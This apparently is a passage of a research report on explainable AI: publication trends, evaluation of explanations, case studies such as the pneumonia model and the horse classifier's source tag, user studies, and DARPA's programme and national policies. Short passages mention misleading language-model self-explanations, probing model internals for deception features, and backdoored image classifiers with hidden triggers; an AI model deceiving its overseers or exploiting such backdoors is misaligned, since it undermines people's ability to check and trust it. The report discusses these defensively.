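Two more recent series each use a consistent method to count papers year by year. One is the Web of Science count for the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence". The other comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It uses keywords to identify papers on transparency and explainability at six AI conferences: AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS.

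| Year | Web of Science, "explainable artificial intelligence" | Change | Six AI conferences, transparency and explainability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | | 134 | |
| 2021 | | | 189 | +41% |
| 2022 | 934 | | 231 | +22% |
| 2023 | 1,274 | +36% | 393 | +70% |
| 2024 | 1,963 | +54% | 355 | −10% |
| 2025 | | | 405 | +14% |

From 2022 to 2024, the Web of Science count grew by an average of 45% a year and the AI Index's conference count by 24%. In 2024, one rose and the other fell. Both can be right, because Web of Science covers journals from every discipline, while the AI Index follows six conferences where AI specialists publish.

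The Scopus search by Palar and colleagues also runs to 2025, but their text gives exact totals only for that year, so a growth rate can't be calculated from them. They write that activity has risen markedly since about 2018. They are less clear about which term is ahead. They say that papers on "explainable" machine learning have outnumbered those on "interpretable" machine learning since 2022, but they also name "interpretable" as the fastest-growing combination, with "interpretability" close behind at 7,767 papers.

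The Web of Science count of 1,963 papers in 2024 and the Scopus count of 8,097 in 2025 can't be joined into one series. The Web of Science figure counts papers with an exact phrase, while the Scopus figure counts papers with two terms that may be sentences apart. Joining them would show a false rise of 312% in one year. Growth rates from different series can still be compared with some caution.

### Has explainability gained share?

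AI research as a whole has also grown fast. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) examined 13 leading AI conferences from 2000 to 2024 and found that publication growth accelerated after 2015 in all five subfields it covered. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted every paper at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS. The total rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, an average of 26% a year. This slightly overstates the growth because IJCAI held no conference in 2014.

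Research on explainability grew much faster than this in the late 2010s. Nauta and colleagues found an average of four papers a year in 2014 and 2015. The other 353 papers in their set appeared from 2016 to 2020, an average of 71 a year, or about 18 times as many. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied are all among Nauta and colleagues' twelve, and those five took until 2024 to grow tenfold. Explainability papers must therefore have become a larger share of the work at these conferences, even allowing for some older papers that the count missed because their titles used other words.

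The gain does not seem to have continued. Stanford HAI groups explainability with privacy, fairness and safety under "responsible AI", and reports that this group has stayed at about 8% of accepted papers at the four general conferences since 2019. Across those four plus AIES and FAccT, transparency and explainability made up 27% of responsible AI papers in 2020, 40% in 2023 and 27% in 2025. If the same shares hold at the four general conferences alone, about 2% of their papers concerned transparency or explainability in both 2020 and 2025. The shares there may differ somewhat, because AIES and FAccT specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI.

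Recent growth in responsible AI research has come mainly from subjects other than explainability. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) reported that responsible AI papers increased by 28.8% in 2024, from 992 to 1,278. Papers on transparency and explainability fell by 10% that year. Between 2023 and 2025, papers on security and safety increased from 276 to 641, while those on transparency and explainability increased from 393 to 405.

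Research on explainable AI appears to have kept growing outside AI conferences, but the evidence doesn't show whether its share of AI research has increased. The Web of Science count grew faster than the conference count, but journals in medicine and engineering have been publishing more AI papers of every kind. Showing a gain in share would require a count of all AI papers in the same database, made in the same way.

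### Where the new papers come from

For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) collected 5,199 papers with a keyword search in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and then curated the collection by hand. He found relative growth in papers from an increasingly diverse set of fields outside computer science. Collaborations and citations across fields also increased.

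The journal articles in *Multiplex coupling* cover themes including brain tumours in magnetic resonance images, plant diseases, remote sensing, financial fraud and chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19. Several themes centre on a standard tool, such as Grad-CAM for images or Shapley values for tables of data. Many groups of articles share keywords like "deep learning" but cite different works. A medical imaging team that adds a Grad-CAM heat map to its tumour classifier contributes a paper to the count, but it may have little contact with the people who develop explanation methods.

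Of the 361 explainable AI papers that Nauta and colleagues kept from large computer science conferences up to 2020, 312 introduced a new method and 49 applied or evaluated existing ones. The number that applied or evaluated existing methods rose substantially in 2019 and again in 2020. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation, and most methods explained single predictions instead of the model as a whole.

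### How many papers test their explanations

Nauta and colleagues checked how each of the 312 papers had evaluated its method, because a new method can produce convincing explanations that are wrong. A third of the papers gave only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. About 58% used a quantitative evaluation, 22% ran a study with human participants, and some did both. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

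Earlier reviews found much less evaluation. According to Nauta and colleagues, only 5% of the papers that Adadi and Berrada analysed evaluated their method and quantified the result. Nunes and Jannach examined 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 and found that 21% contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues conclude that evaluation has become more extensive, but acknowledge that choosing leading conferences may have raised their figures. Their own data partly support this conclusion, since the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the years and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly.

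A quantitative evaluation doesn't necessarily test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties that an evaluation might measure, including correctness, their term for faithfulness, and coherence, which is agreement with what people already know and believe. Among the papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured only one property, often coherence.

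The difference matters because a wrong explanation can score well for coherence. Suppose a lender's model relies on applicants' postcodes, but an explanation method attributes a refusal to a late payment. A loan officer would find that explanation sensible, so it would score well. An accurate explanation that named the postcode might score badly.

One test of an explanation's correctness replaces the model's parameters with random numbers and generates the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the model learnt. An explanation that does change may still be unfaithful, so the test can only expose failures. Nauta and colleagues' table of evaluation methods lists five papers that used this test and about 60 that checked explanations against expectations based on domain knowledge. Other papers tested correctness in different ways, most often by deleting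 the features an explanation marked as important and measuring how much the model's output changed.

Some researchers propose transparent models without a quantitative test because they consider such models interpretable by design. Nauta and colleagues cite others who would hold transparent models to the same standard as post-hoc methods.

### How many papers test them with people

Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) give the lowest estimate of human testing in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian's help, they identified 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 253 also contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in evaluating a method. The researchers examined those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included some form of human study.

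That is about a thirtieth of Nauta and colleagues' 22%, and much of the gap comes from their different denominators. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method and had passed a manual check. Suh and colleagues counted every paper that matched their keywords. Many of these had no new method to test, because keyword matches can include reviews, applications of existing tools and papers that mention interpretability only briefly.

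Suh and colleagues may also have missed some studies. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of 312 papers, or about 69. That is more than half of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found among nearly 60 times as many papers. Either their search terms missed many experiments or they defined human validation more strictly. The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound for the literature in its widest sense, and the 22% as a figure for new methods at selective conferences up to 2020.

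Some researchers cited by Nauta and colleagues doubt that every method needs a user study. They argue that participants prefer simple explanations close to their expectations, which penalises methods that reflect a network's actual behaviour more accurately. Automated tests are also cheaper and easier to repeat. But they can't show that a refused applicant understands an explanation or knows what to do next, and many papers claim that their explanations help people. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of new methods tested with people stayed at around 20%, while the number of papers rose steeply.

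## The demand for understanding models

People would still want explanations of AI models if no law required them. A developer needs to find out why a model fails on certain inputs, a loan officer needs to know when to overrule it, and a scientist may want to know what it has learnt about a disease. In 2018, Adadi and Berrada sorted such motives into four reasons, which Vilone and Longo summarise:

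- To justify: explanations make it easier to defend a model's decisions.
- To control: explanations let people debug a model and spot its flaws.
- To improve: explanations help researchers make a model more accurate and efficient.
- To discover: explanations help people extract new knowledge, such as unknown relationships in the data.

Control, improvement and discovery belong to the demand for understanding because they give people reasons to examine a model whether or not the law requires it. Justification belongs partly to this demand and partly to regulation. A lender may explain a refusal because a regulator requires it, but physicians wanted reasons from MYCIN even though no rule required them.

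Zerilli (2022) argues in *Philosophy of Science* that most research on explainable AI aims to help people judge whether an automated decision is justified, and that control and improvement have tended to be secondary. If he is right, much of the literature addresses the one reason for explanation that both drivers share.

The best argument for understanding models is that it exposes faults that don't show up in accuracy scores. Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out data, which are records set aside before training. These records come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks, so a model that exploits a quirk still scores well. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list three things people can check once they understand a model: whether its training data were biased, whether small malicious changes to an input could alter its prediction, and whether only meaningful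 variables affect its output.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit high-risk ones. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor.

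In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana, who trained the neural network, describes another program that learned readable rules from the same records. It was less accurate than the network, but it produced a rule that anyone could question: a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

The team took the rule to the project's doctors, who said it was probably a true pattern in the data. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, so patients with asthma probably went straight into hospital, and possibly into intensive care. This aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that patients with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

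To illustrate the danger with invented numbers, suppose 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if they stayed at home, but intensive care reduces this to 5%. Among other pneumonia patients, 10% die. A model trained on these records correctly learns that asthma patients die half as often as others. It also predicts deaths accurately in held-out records, because those patients received the same care. But if a hospital uses the model to send asthma patients home, 20% of them will die.

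The researchers knew about the asthma pattern and could have corrected the network for it, but they were more worried about similar patterns that no rule had revealed. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower accuracy. That model had also learnt the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

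Two decades later, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tried to avoid this sacrifice of accuracy. They used a generalised additive model, which has a separate curve for each input, and added terms for some pairs of inputs, like the interaction in the credit formula. The model predicted pneumonia risk about as well as the best black boxes, and doctors could inspect and edit each of its parts.

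Caruana (2022) reports that chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk of death in such a model. The model's curves sometimes jumped at round numbers, which he attributes almost always to human behaviour or policy. This is an example of the fourth reason, discovery, although it reveals more about how hospitals treat patients than about the disease itself.

Caruana considers the uncorrected model good for a health insurer, which only needs to predict what will happen to patients under ordinary care. The same model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An accuracy score cannot reveal this difference, because the difference depends on how people use the predictions.

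The case is strong evidence for the value of transparent models but weaker evidence about post-hoc explanations, since nobody explained the neural network. The researchers noticed the problem because a different model had learnt a readable rule, and they understood the rule because they could ask doctors about it.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

Post-hoc explanations exposed a fault in a well-known image classifier. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs with high accuracy on test images. For each photograph, they traced the classifier's score back to the pixels and drew a heat map of the areas that contributed to it.

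On some horse photographs, the map highlighted the lower left corner instead of the animal. The corner contained a source tag, a line of text identifying where the picture came from. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which was distinctive of that category. The same kind of map showed that a deep neural network relied mainly on the horse and its rider.

They then edited some pictures to test whether the tag mattered. When they removed it from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture a horse. This test is important because a heat map alone is only a hypothesis about the model. The experiment did not change the classifier, so repairing it would still require removing the tags from the training data or finding other data.

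Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse called Hans that appeared to understand human language. Hans was in fact reading the questioners' faces, and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

Finding the tag by eye takes luck, since nobody looks through thousands of heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced SpRAy, which clusters the heat maps so that a person can look at only a few from each cluster. A cluster of photographs whose heat maps highlight one corner is a reason to investigate.

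Backgrounds can mislead a classifier in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, three still trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

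This small experiment directly supports the claim that explanations help technically trained people find faults. But the test was easy, because the researchers had planted an obvious fault that their method could display. A developer looking for an unknown fault in a good model has a harder task.

### Who uses explanations inside organisations

Debugging was also the main use of explanations in companies and other organisations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 of them were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so worked at about 20 companies, universities and non-profit organisations, and were asked how their organisations used explanations. About half of this group were research scientists or engineers,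 and a third were executives.

The data scientists without explanation tools mostly wanted help with debugging. They struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop and what further data to collect. Some also wanted warnings when the data changed after a model went into use. They could already measure how much each feature had changed, but couldn't tell whether the changed features were important to the model's predictions.

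Organisations that already used explanations most often gave them to the engineers who had built the models. Bhatt and colleagues describe eight uses in detail. Engineers received the explanations in five, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in one each. None of the eight served the people affected by the decisions. Six of the eight used feature importance, and no interviewee reported using a global explanation in a working product.

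The interviews also suggest why so few explanations reached the public. Explanations often conflicted with domain experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had learnt a coincidence in the data. Engineers could use such explanations to find faults, but showing them to customers was risky. Some methods were also too slow to run while a customer waited, realistic counterfactuals were hard to generate, and some explanations could leak private data.

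Two papers from the same period describe the mismatch through the questions people ask. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) says that a builder asks whether the system works as intended, while a person affected by it asks "Am I being treated fairly?" or what to do differently next time. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) finds that existing methods answer many of the experts' questions about debugging, reliability and validation, but often fail to explain decisions in a way that is both true to the model and understandable to outsiders.

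Not all of this use by engineers is evidence for the first driver. Financial firms told the interviewers that every model had to pass an internal audit because of regulatory requirements, and that they saw explanations as a way to check whether a model was sound. An engineer at a bank may therefore use the same feature attribution to find a bug and to satisfy the auditors. A research scientist at one organisation said that executives strongly promoted explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues note that it sometimes became a formality.

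Most of the organisations in the sample that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in transparency than others. The interviews took place before chatbots became common and do not cover how organisations explain language models.

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) write in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* that the practical value of explanation methods has still not been sufficiently validated in real-world settings. They read 274 papers on healthcare applications in full and kept 82. Of the papers they rejected, 84 contained no user study, 19 used a person pretending to be an AI system, and 18 tested participants who lacked the relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training judging breast cancer predictions.

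### Whether explanations improve decisions

Unlike engineers, loan officers and doctors want explanations to help them decide whether to follow a model's advice. Many experiments have tested whether explanations improve these decisions, and the average benefit is small.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people chose between predefined answers, and the researchers could check whether each choice was right. Haag expressed the results as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group.

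| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, the difference of 0.52 would equal about 5 points and the difference of 0.09 just under 1 point. Most of the gain therefore comes from the AI system's advice, and explanations add little. Their benefit may be even smaller than this, since the studies with the weakest methods reported the largest benefits.

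Haag also compared types of explanation and found effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The disappointing average is therefore hard to attribute to a poor choice of explanation type.

An explanation can also make people too willing to follow a system that is wrong, which is called over-reliance. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment in which people relied too much on mistaken but confident AI advice, and did so more when the advice came with examples than with features or rules. However, Ziadeh and Knoche cite other studies that found little or no such bias.

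Making an AI system's explanations more persuasive doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the participants who saw only an AI system's predictions made more accurate decisions than the system itself. The proportion was similar for people who also read a neutral explanation, but lower for those who read explanations written to be either highly persuasive or unpersuasive. This comparison was exploratory, but the experiment's other results also showed no benefit from persuasive explanations.

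Whether an explanation helps may depend on how much it adds to what a person can already see. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations barely helped. Readers can usually recognise a negative text themselves, so highlighting its negative words tells them little. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, to find out what information they lack.

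Experts don't necessarily benefit more from explanations than other people do, and working better with a model doesn't always require understanding it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data including an experiment in which dermatologists did no better with explained AI advice than with plain advice. Their accuracy rose by 3 percentage points under an alternative procedure, in which a doctor and the AI system judged each case separately and a second doctor decided the cases on which they disagreed. Across 16 tests with 1,423 participants, the alternative was more accurate than explained advice in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three.

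Most experiments may also give people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the people or the AI alone. In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right.

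When people received explanations but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (standardised difference −0.31). When they received both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but its credible interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI system is. This is plausible but unproven, because none of the studies varied only the feedback, and just 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback.

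Feedback may be hard to arrange in the jobs where people most want explanations. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Another option is to ask people to think harder. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in one experiment on predicting diabetes.

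These results are stronger evidence against the claim that explanations improve decisions than against the claim that they help people understand models. Haag excluded experiments that tested understanding more directly by asking participants to predict a model's output, and he did not consider engineers looking for faults. The demand could also be real even if explanations do not help, since researchers could have written thousands of papers because they expected a benefit.

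### Why developers study the inside of language models

AI companies now employ researchers to study the internals of their own models, for reasons like those of the pneumonia researchers. A language model performs so many tasks that no set of tests can cover them all. It may do well on the tested tasks and still have learnt something harmful that appears only in others. Sharkey and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability could provide greater assurance about how AI systems behave (control, in Adadi and Berrada's terms) and help answer scientific questions about intelligence (discovery).

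A developer could instead ask the model to explain itself, which takes far fewer resources. But Mayne and colleagues found that the self-explanations they tested were helpful on average and sometimes highly misleading, so developers have a reason to want evidence beyond the model's own account.

Evidence from a model's internals also has weaknesses, and the features that sparse autoencoders find, for instance, are unstable. A developer who finds a feature that seems to represent deception still has to test it, as Lapuschkin's team tested the source tag. Failing to find such a feature is even weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the method may have missed it.

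*Explanations are a Means to an End* treats the search for threats in a model's behaviour as a decision problem. By the paper's standard, which it also applies to advice for human decision-makers, an explanation is valuable to the extent that it helps someone decide better. A developer, for example, might have to decide whether to release a model or train it further, and the explanation would have to improve on what ordinary tests already reveal.

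## Government research programmes and national strategies

Governments can encourage research on explainable AI without legally requiring explanations. They can fund researchers, name explanation as a priority in a national strategy, or publish guidance for organisations that use AI. Funding has the most direct effect because funded teams have to deliver results. A strategy changes little unless a funding agency acts on it, and guidance works only if organisations choose to follow it.

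### DARPA's call of 2016

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the best-known programme. In its August 2016 call for proposals, DARPA argued that machine learning would soon produce autonomous systems, but that their inability to explain themselves would limit their usefulness to the armed forces. It cited the 2004 paper that had introduced the name "Explainable AI" in its account of the Army training game. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write that the agency preferred this name to "interpretable" or "transparent" AI because it wanted to use the psychology of explanation as well as machine learning.

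The programme's intended user was someone who depends on an AI system's output at work. DARPA's examples included an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate further, and a test operator who has to decide how to use an autonomous vehicle in future missions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specified that the user would be an expert in the subject but not in AI. The programme was not intended for people affected by AI decisions, such as refused loan applicants.

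DARPA offered contracts and cooperative agreements but no grants, and it excluded research that would mainly bring gradual improvements. Teams had to build complete systems that combined an explainable model with an interface that presented its explanations. They also had to send monthly reports, host site visits and hand over working software at the end. A separate team would study the psychology of explanation and advise the others.

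### Three technical strategies

The call described three strategies for making models explainable, as illustrations and not as requirements.

Deep explanation changes or adds to a deep neural network so that it learns features people can understand or generates explanations itself. A team led by Raytheon BBN, for example, matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If those neurons were active when the network recognised a bicycle, the system could report that it was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

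DARPA wanted interpretable models, whose structure people can follow, as alternatives to deep networks. This report calls them transparent models. One of DARPA's examples was the Bayesian rule list, a compact set of rules learnt from data. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas worked on a family of probabilistic models that includes decision trees.

Model induction treats any existing model as a black box and builds a surrogate model for it. DARPA's example was LIME. Charles River Analytics extended the idea by looking for familiar concepts inside a network and systematically including or removing them to see how the output changed. It used these experiments to build a causal model, from which it generated narrative explanations.

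DARPA also suggested that model induction might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This aim is risky because, as Lipton argued about text explanations, a plausible story may not be faithful to the model.

DARPA pursued all three strategies because it believed that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain, and it wanted to offer developers a range of compromises between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate this conflict with a graph of different techniques, but they label it "notional" because it shows an assumption rather than measurements. Caruana and colleagues had already built an exception in 2015, a pneumonia model that was both accurate and readable.

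### Teams and money

The programme began in May 2017 and was due to last four years. Eleven teams developed systems, most of them led by universities. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems and three on both. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the work on psychology, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification*, a budget document from February 2018, lists $11.1 million for the programme in the 2017 fiscal year, $18.4 million in 2018 and a request for $22 million in 2019. These total $51.5 million, with about two years of the programme still to go. An equal split of the whole 2018 budget would have given each of the twelve research teams about $1.5 million. That could support a sizeable research group, but several teams included three or more institutions.

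The budget also describes Assured Autonomy, a programme on guaranteeing the safety of autonomous systems that learn, as an outgrowth of the explainable AI programme. DARPA requested $18 million for Assured Autonomy in 2019. Together the two programmes accounted for half of the $80 million requested for the agency's project on language understanding and human-machine cooperation. The stated purpose of the explainable AI programme was to make developers, users and senior leaders confident enough to deploy AI. A government department therefore wanted AI to be understandable without any law requiring explanations.

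### How DARPA tested explanations on people

DARPA required experiments with people, which most research on explanation methods at the time lacked. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for these experiments:

- People do a task with the new system, which explains every recommendation or action.
- They use the same system with its explanations switched off.
- They use it with only some of its explanations.
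- They use a leading conventional system that cannot explain itself.

The second condition is important because a new system may help people just by being more accurate. Suppose analysts find 70% of the relevant videos with the conventional system, 73% with the new system when it gives no explanations, and 75% when it gives them. The full system improves the result by five percentage points, but the explanations account for only two of them.

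The evaluators planned to measure users' satisfaction, understanding of the system and performance on the task, and whether users trusted the system at the right times. They would test understanding partly by asking users to predict the system's behaviour in new situations. They would also judge the explanations against criteria for a good explanation, and measure the underlying model's accuracy to check whether explainability had reduced it.

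None of the user measures directly checks whether an explanation matches the model's computation. Testing whether users can predict the system's behaviour comes closest, but it has the same limits as the prediction test that Mayne and colleagues used on language models.

The original call also included a measure of whether users could find and correct a system's mistakes. DARPA expected this to be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time, and its later evaluation framework lists the measure as extra credit.

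### What the programme's managers reported in 2021

By July 2021, the programme's studies had involved about 12,700 participants. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides he presented as programme manager, that 10,800 of them took part without supervision, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Researchers supervised the other 1,900. The programme tested explanations on an unusually large number of people, but about 85% took part in a format that suits the public better than the intelligence analysts and vehicle operators DARPA had in mind.

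Turek found that users preferred AI systems that explained their decisions. However, explanations improved users' performance only when the task was difficult enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most helpful when the AI system was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. Some measurements also changed over time, which is a reason to be cautious about single-session experiments.

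A preference for explanations is weak evidence that they work, because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them. The finding about difficulty is more informative and fits the two experiments on judging texts, in which explanations helped mainly with the harder task. It may also partly explain why the average benefit Haag found was small, because an average can combine tasks where explanations help with tasks where they only add work. Turek's slides give no effect sizes for these findings, so they can't be compared directly with Haag's figures.

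In one project, researchers from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on an algorithm that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in medical images. Their method taught radiologists how the algorithm made decisions by showing them examples chosen from what it had learnt. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This is good evidence that they understood the algorithm, but it doesn't show that they made better diagnoses.

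Another project, at Carnegie Mellon University, studied poisoned image classifiers, whose training an attacker has tampered with so that they work normally until a hidden trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in an image. The researchers built a tool that alters images to produce an estimate of the trigger, which a person can cut out and test on other images. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detection systems. The researchers also found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model. Like the source tag in the horse photographs, this case supports using explanations to find faults.

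Explanation methods sometimes improved the models themselves. Guided zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, compares the parts of an image that led to a classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and can correct the decision if the two don't match. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird photographs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. It works without a user reading an explanation, so it counts as improvement in Adadi and Berrada's terms rather than as help for DARPA's intended user.

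Berkeley researchers also let people give a self-driving car written advice, such as a driving rule. According to Turek, this increased users' trust significantly more than the car's explanations alone. Advice can also supply knowledge that was missing from the model's training, so the added trust may be partly justified.

One team's less optimistic account of its work, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, reports that many agents trained by reinforcement learning seemed to perform well but were extremely brittle and hard to explain. DARPA's call had assumed that effective systems were hard to explain because they were complex, but some of these agents may not have learnt anything coherent enough to explain. The team also concluded that explanations need to be closely tailored to each scenario, which makes the general-purpose software that DARPA wanted harder to produce.

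DARPA's 2016 call focused on the end user, but Turek's later slides also list developers, policymakers and regulators, who need decisions to meet policy and regulatory requirements. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had included regulators among the audiences in their 2019 review. By the end of the programme, its managers recognised both of the review's goals, understanding models and complying with regulation.

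### National strategies

While DARPA's teams were working, other governments began to mention explainability in their AI plans. China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. Its aims for basic research included machine learning that is highly explainable and generalises well. The plan set goals up to 2030 and left ministries and funding bodies to finance particular topics. The National Natural Science Foundation of China later opened a major research plan to fund work on explainable and general-purpose AI methods.

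In March 2018, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered a report on AI strategy to the French government. It recommended support for research on more explainable models, more intelligible user interfaces, and the cognitive processes that make an explanation satisfactory. These subjects are almost the same as the three problems in DARPA's call. At the time, President Macron announced about €1.5 billion of public money for AI as a whole.

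The European Commission's strategy, a communication called *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, followed in April 2018. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, say it treated explainability as a high-level aspiration, mentioning it in connection with trust, transparency and bias. The Commission also planned about €1.5 billion of EU research spending on AI from 2018 to 2020. As in France, this budget was for AI as a whole.

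The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group the Commission appointed, made "explicability" one of its ethical principles. Under this principle, people should be able to find out what an AI system can do, what it is for, and how and why it reaches its decisions. Nannini and colleagues point out that the group distinguished technical explainability, which concerns a system's decisions, from a broader kind that also covers its purpose and design choices. For the refused loan, a technical explanation would show how many points the model attributed to the debt and the late payment, while a broader one would also cover why the bank uses a model and why it chose those two facts.

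The experts said that explanations should suit the audience's expertise and that the need for explanation should depend on how serious a decision's consequences could be. They accepted that some systems can't be explained directly and suggested indirect checks for those. The guidelines were voluntary and came with no research budget. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI did set out plans to coordinate research and innovation across Europe, but Nannini and colleagues found that it barely mentioned explainability.

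The US executive order of February 2019, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, told federal agencies to treat AI as a research priority but provided no new money. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to plan the government's part in technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI. DARPA's explainable AI programme was already in its second year by then.

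Of these documents, the Chinese plan and the French report most clearly identify explainability as a subject for research. DARPA set aside a specific sum for it, but neither of these documents did. It is therefore hard to tell from governments' general AI budgets how much they spent on explanation, and adding up those budgets would greatly exaggerate the support for it.

### Guidance from NIST and the UK

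NIST published a draft of *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in August 2020 and the final version in September 2021. Under these principles, a system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs (explanation)
- give explanations that the intended audience can understand (meaningful)
- give explanations that correctly reflect how it produced the output (explanation accuracy)
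- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output (knowledge limits).

Explanation accuracy is close to what researchers call faithfulness. NIST separates it from the principle that explanations should be meaningful, so an explanation can meet one principle and fail the other. DARPA's satisfaction ratings could hide this conflict. For example, an explanation of the loan refusal that mentions only the late payment is easy to understand but inaccurate. The knowledge limits principle goes beyond explanation in the usual sense. A lender's model trained on salaried workers would meet it by declining to score a self-employed applicant unlike anyone in its data.

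In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* in May 2020. It gives organisations practical advice on explaining decisions to the people affected, and so serves the audience that DARPA had left out. It is not legally binding itself, although it also helps organisations understand duties they have under data protection law. The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation, which could apply to the refused loan as follows:

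| Type | What the applicant could learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Which facts led to the refusal, in plain language |
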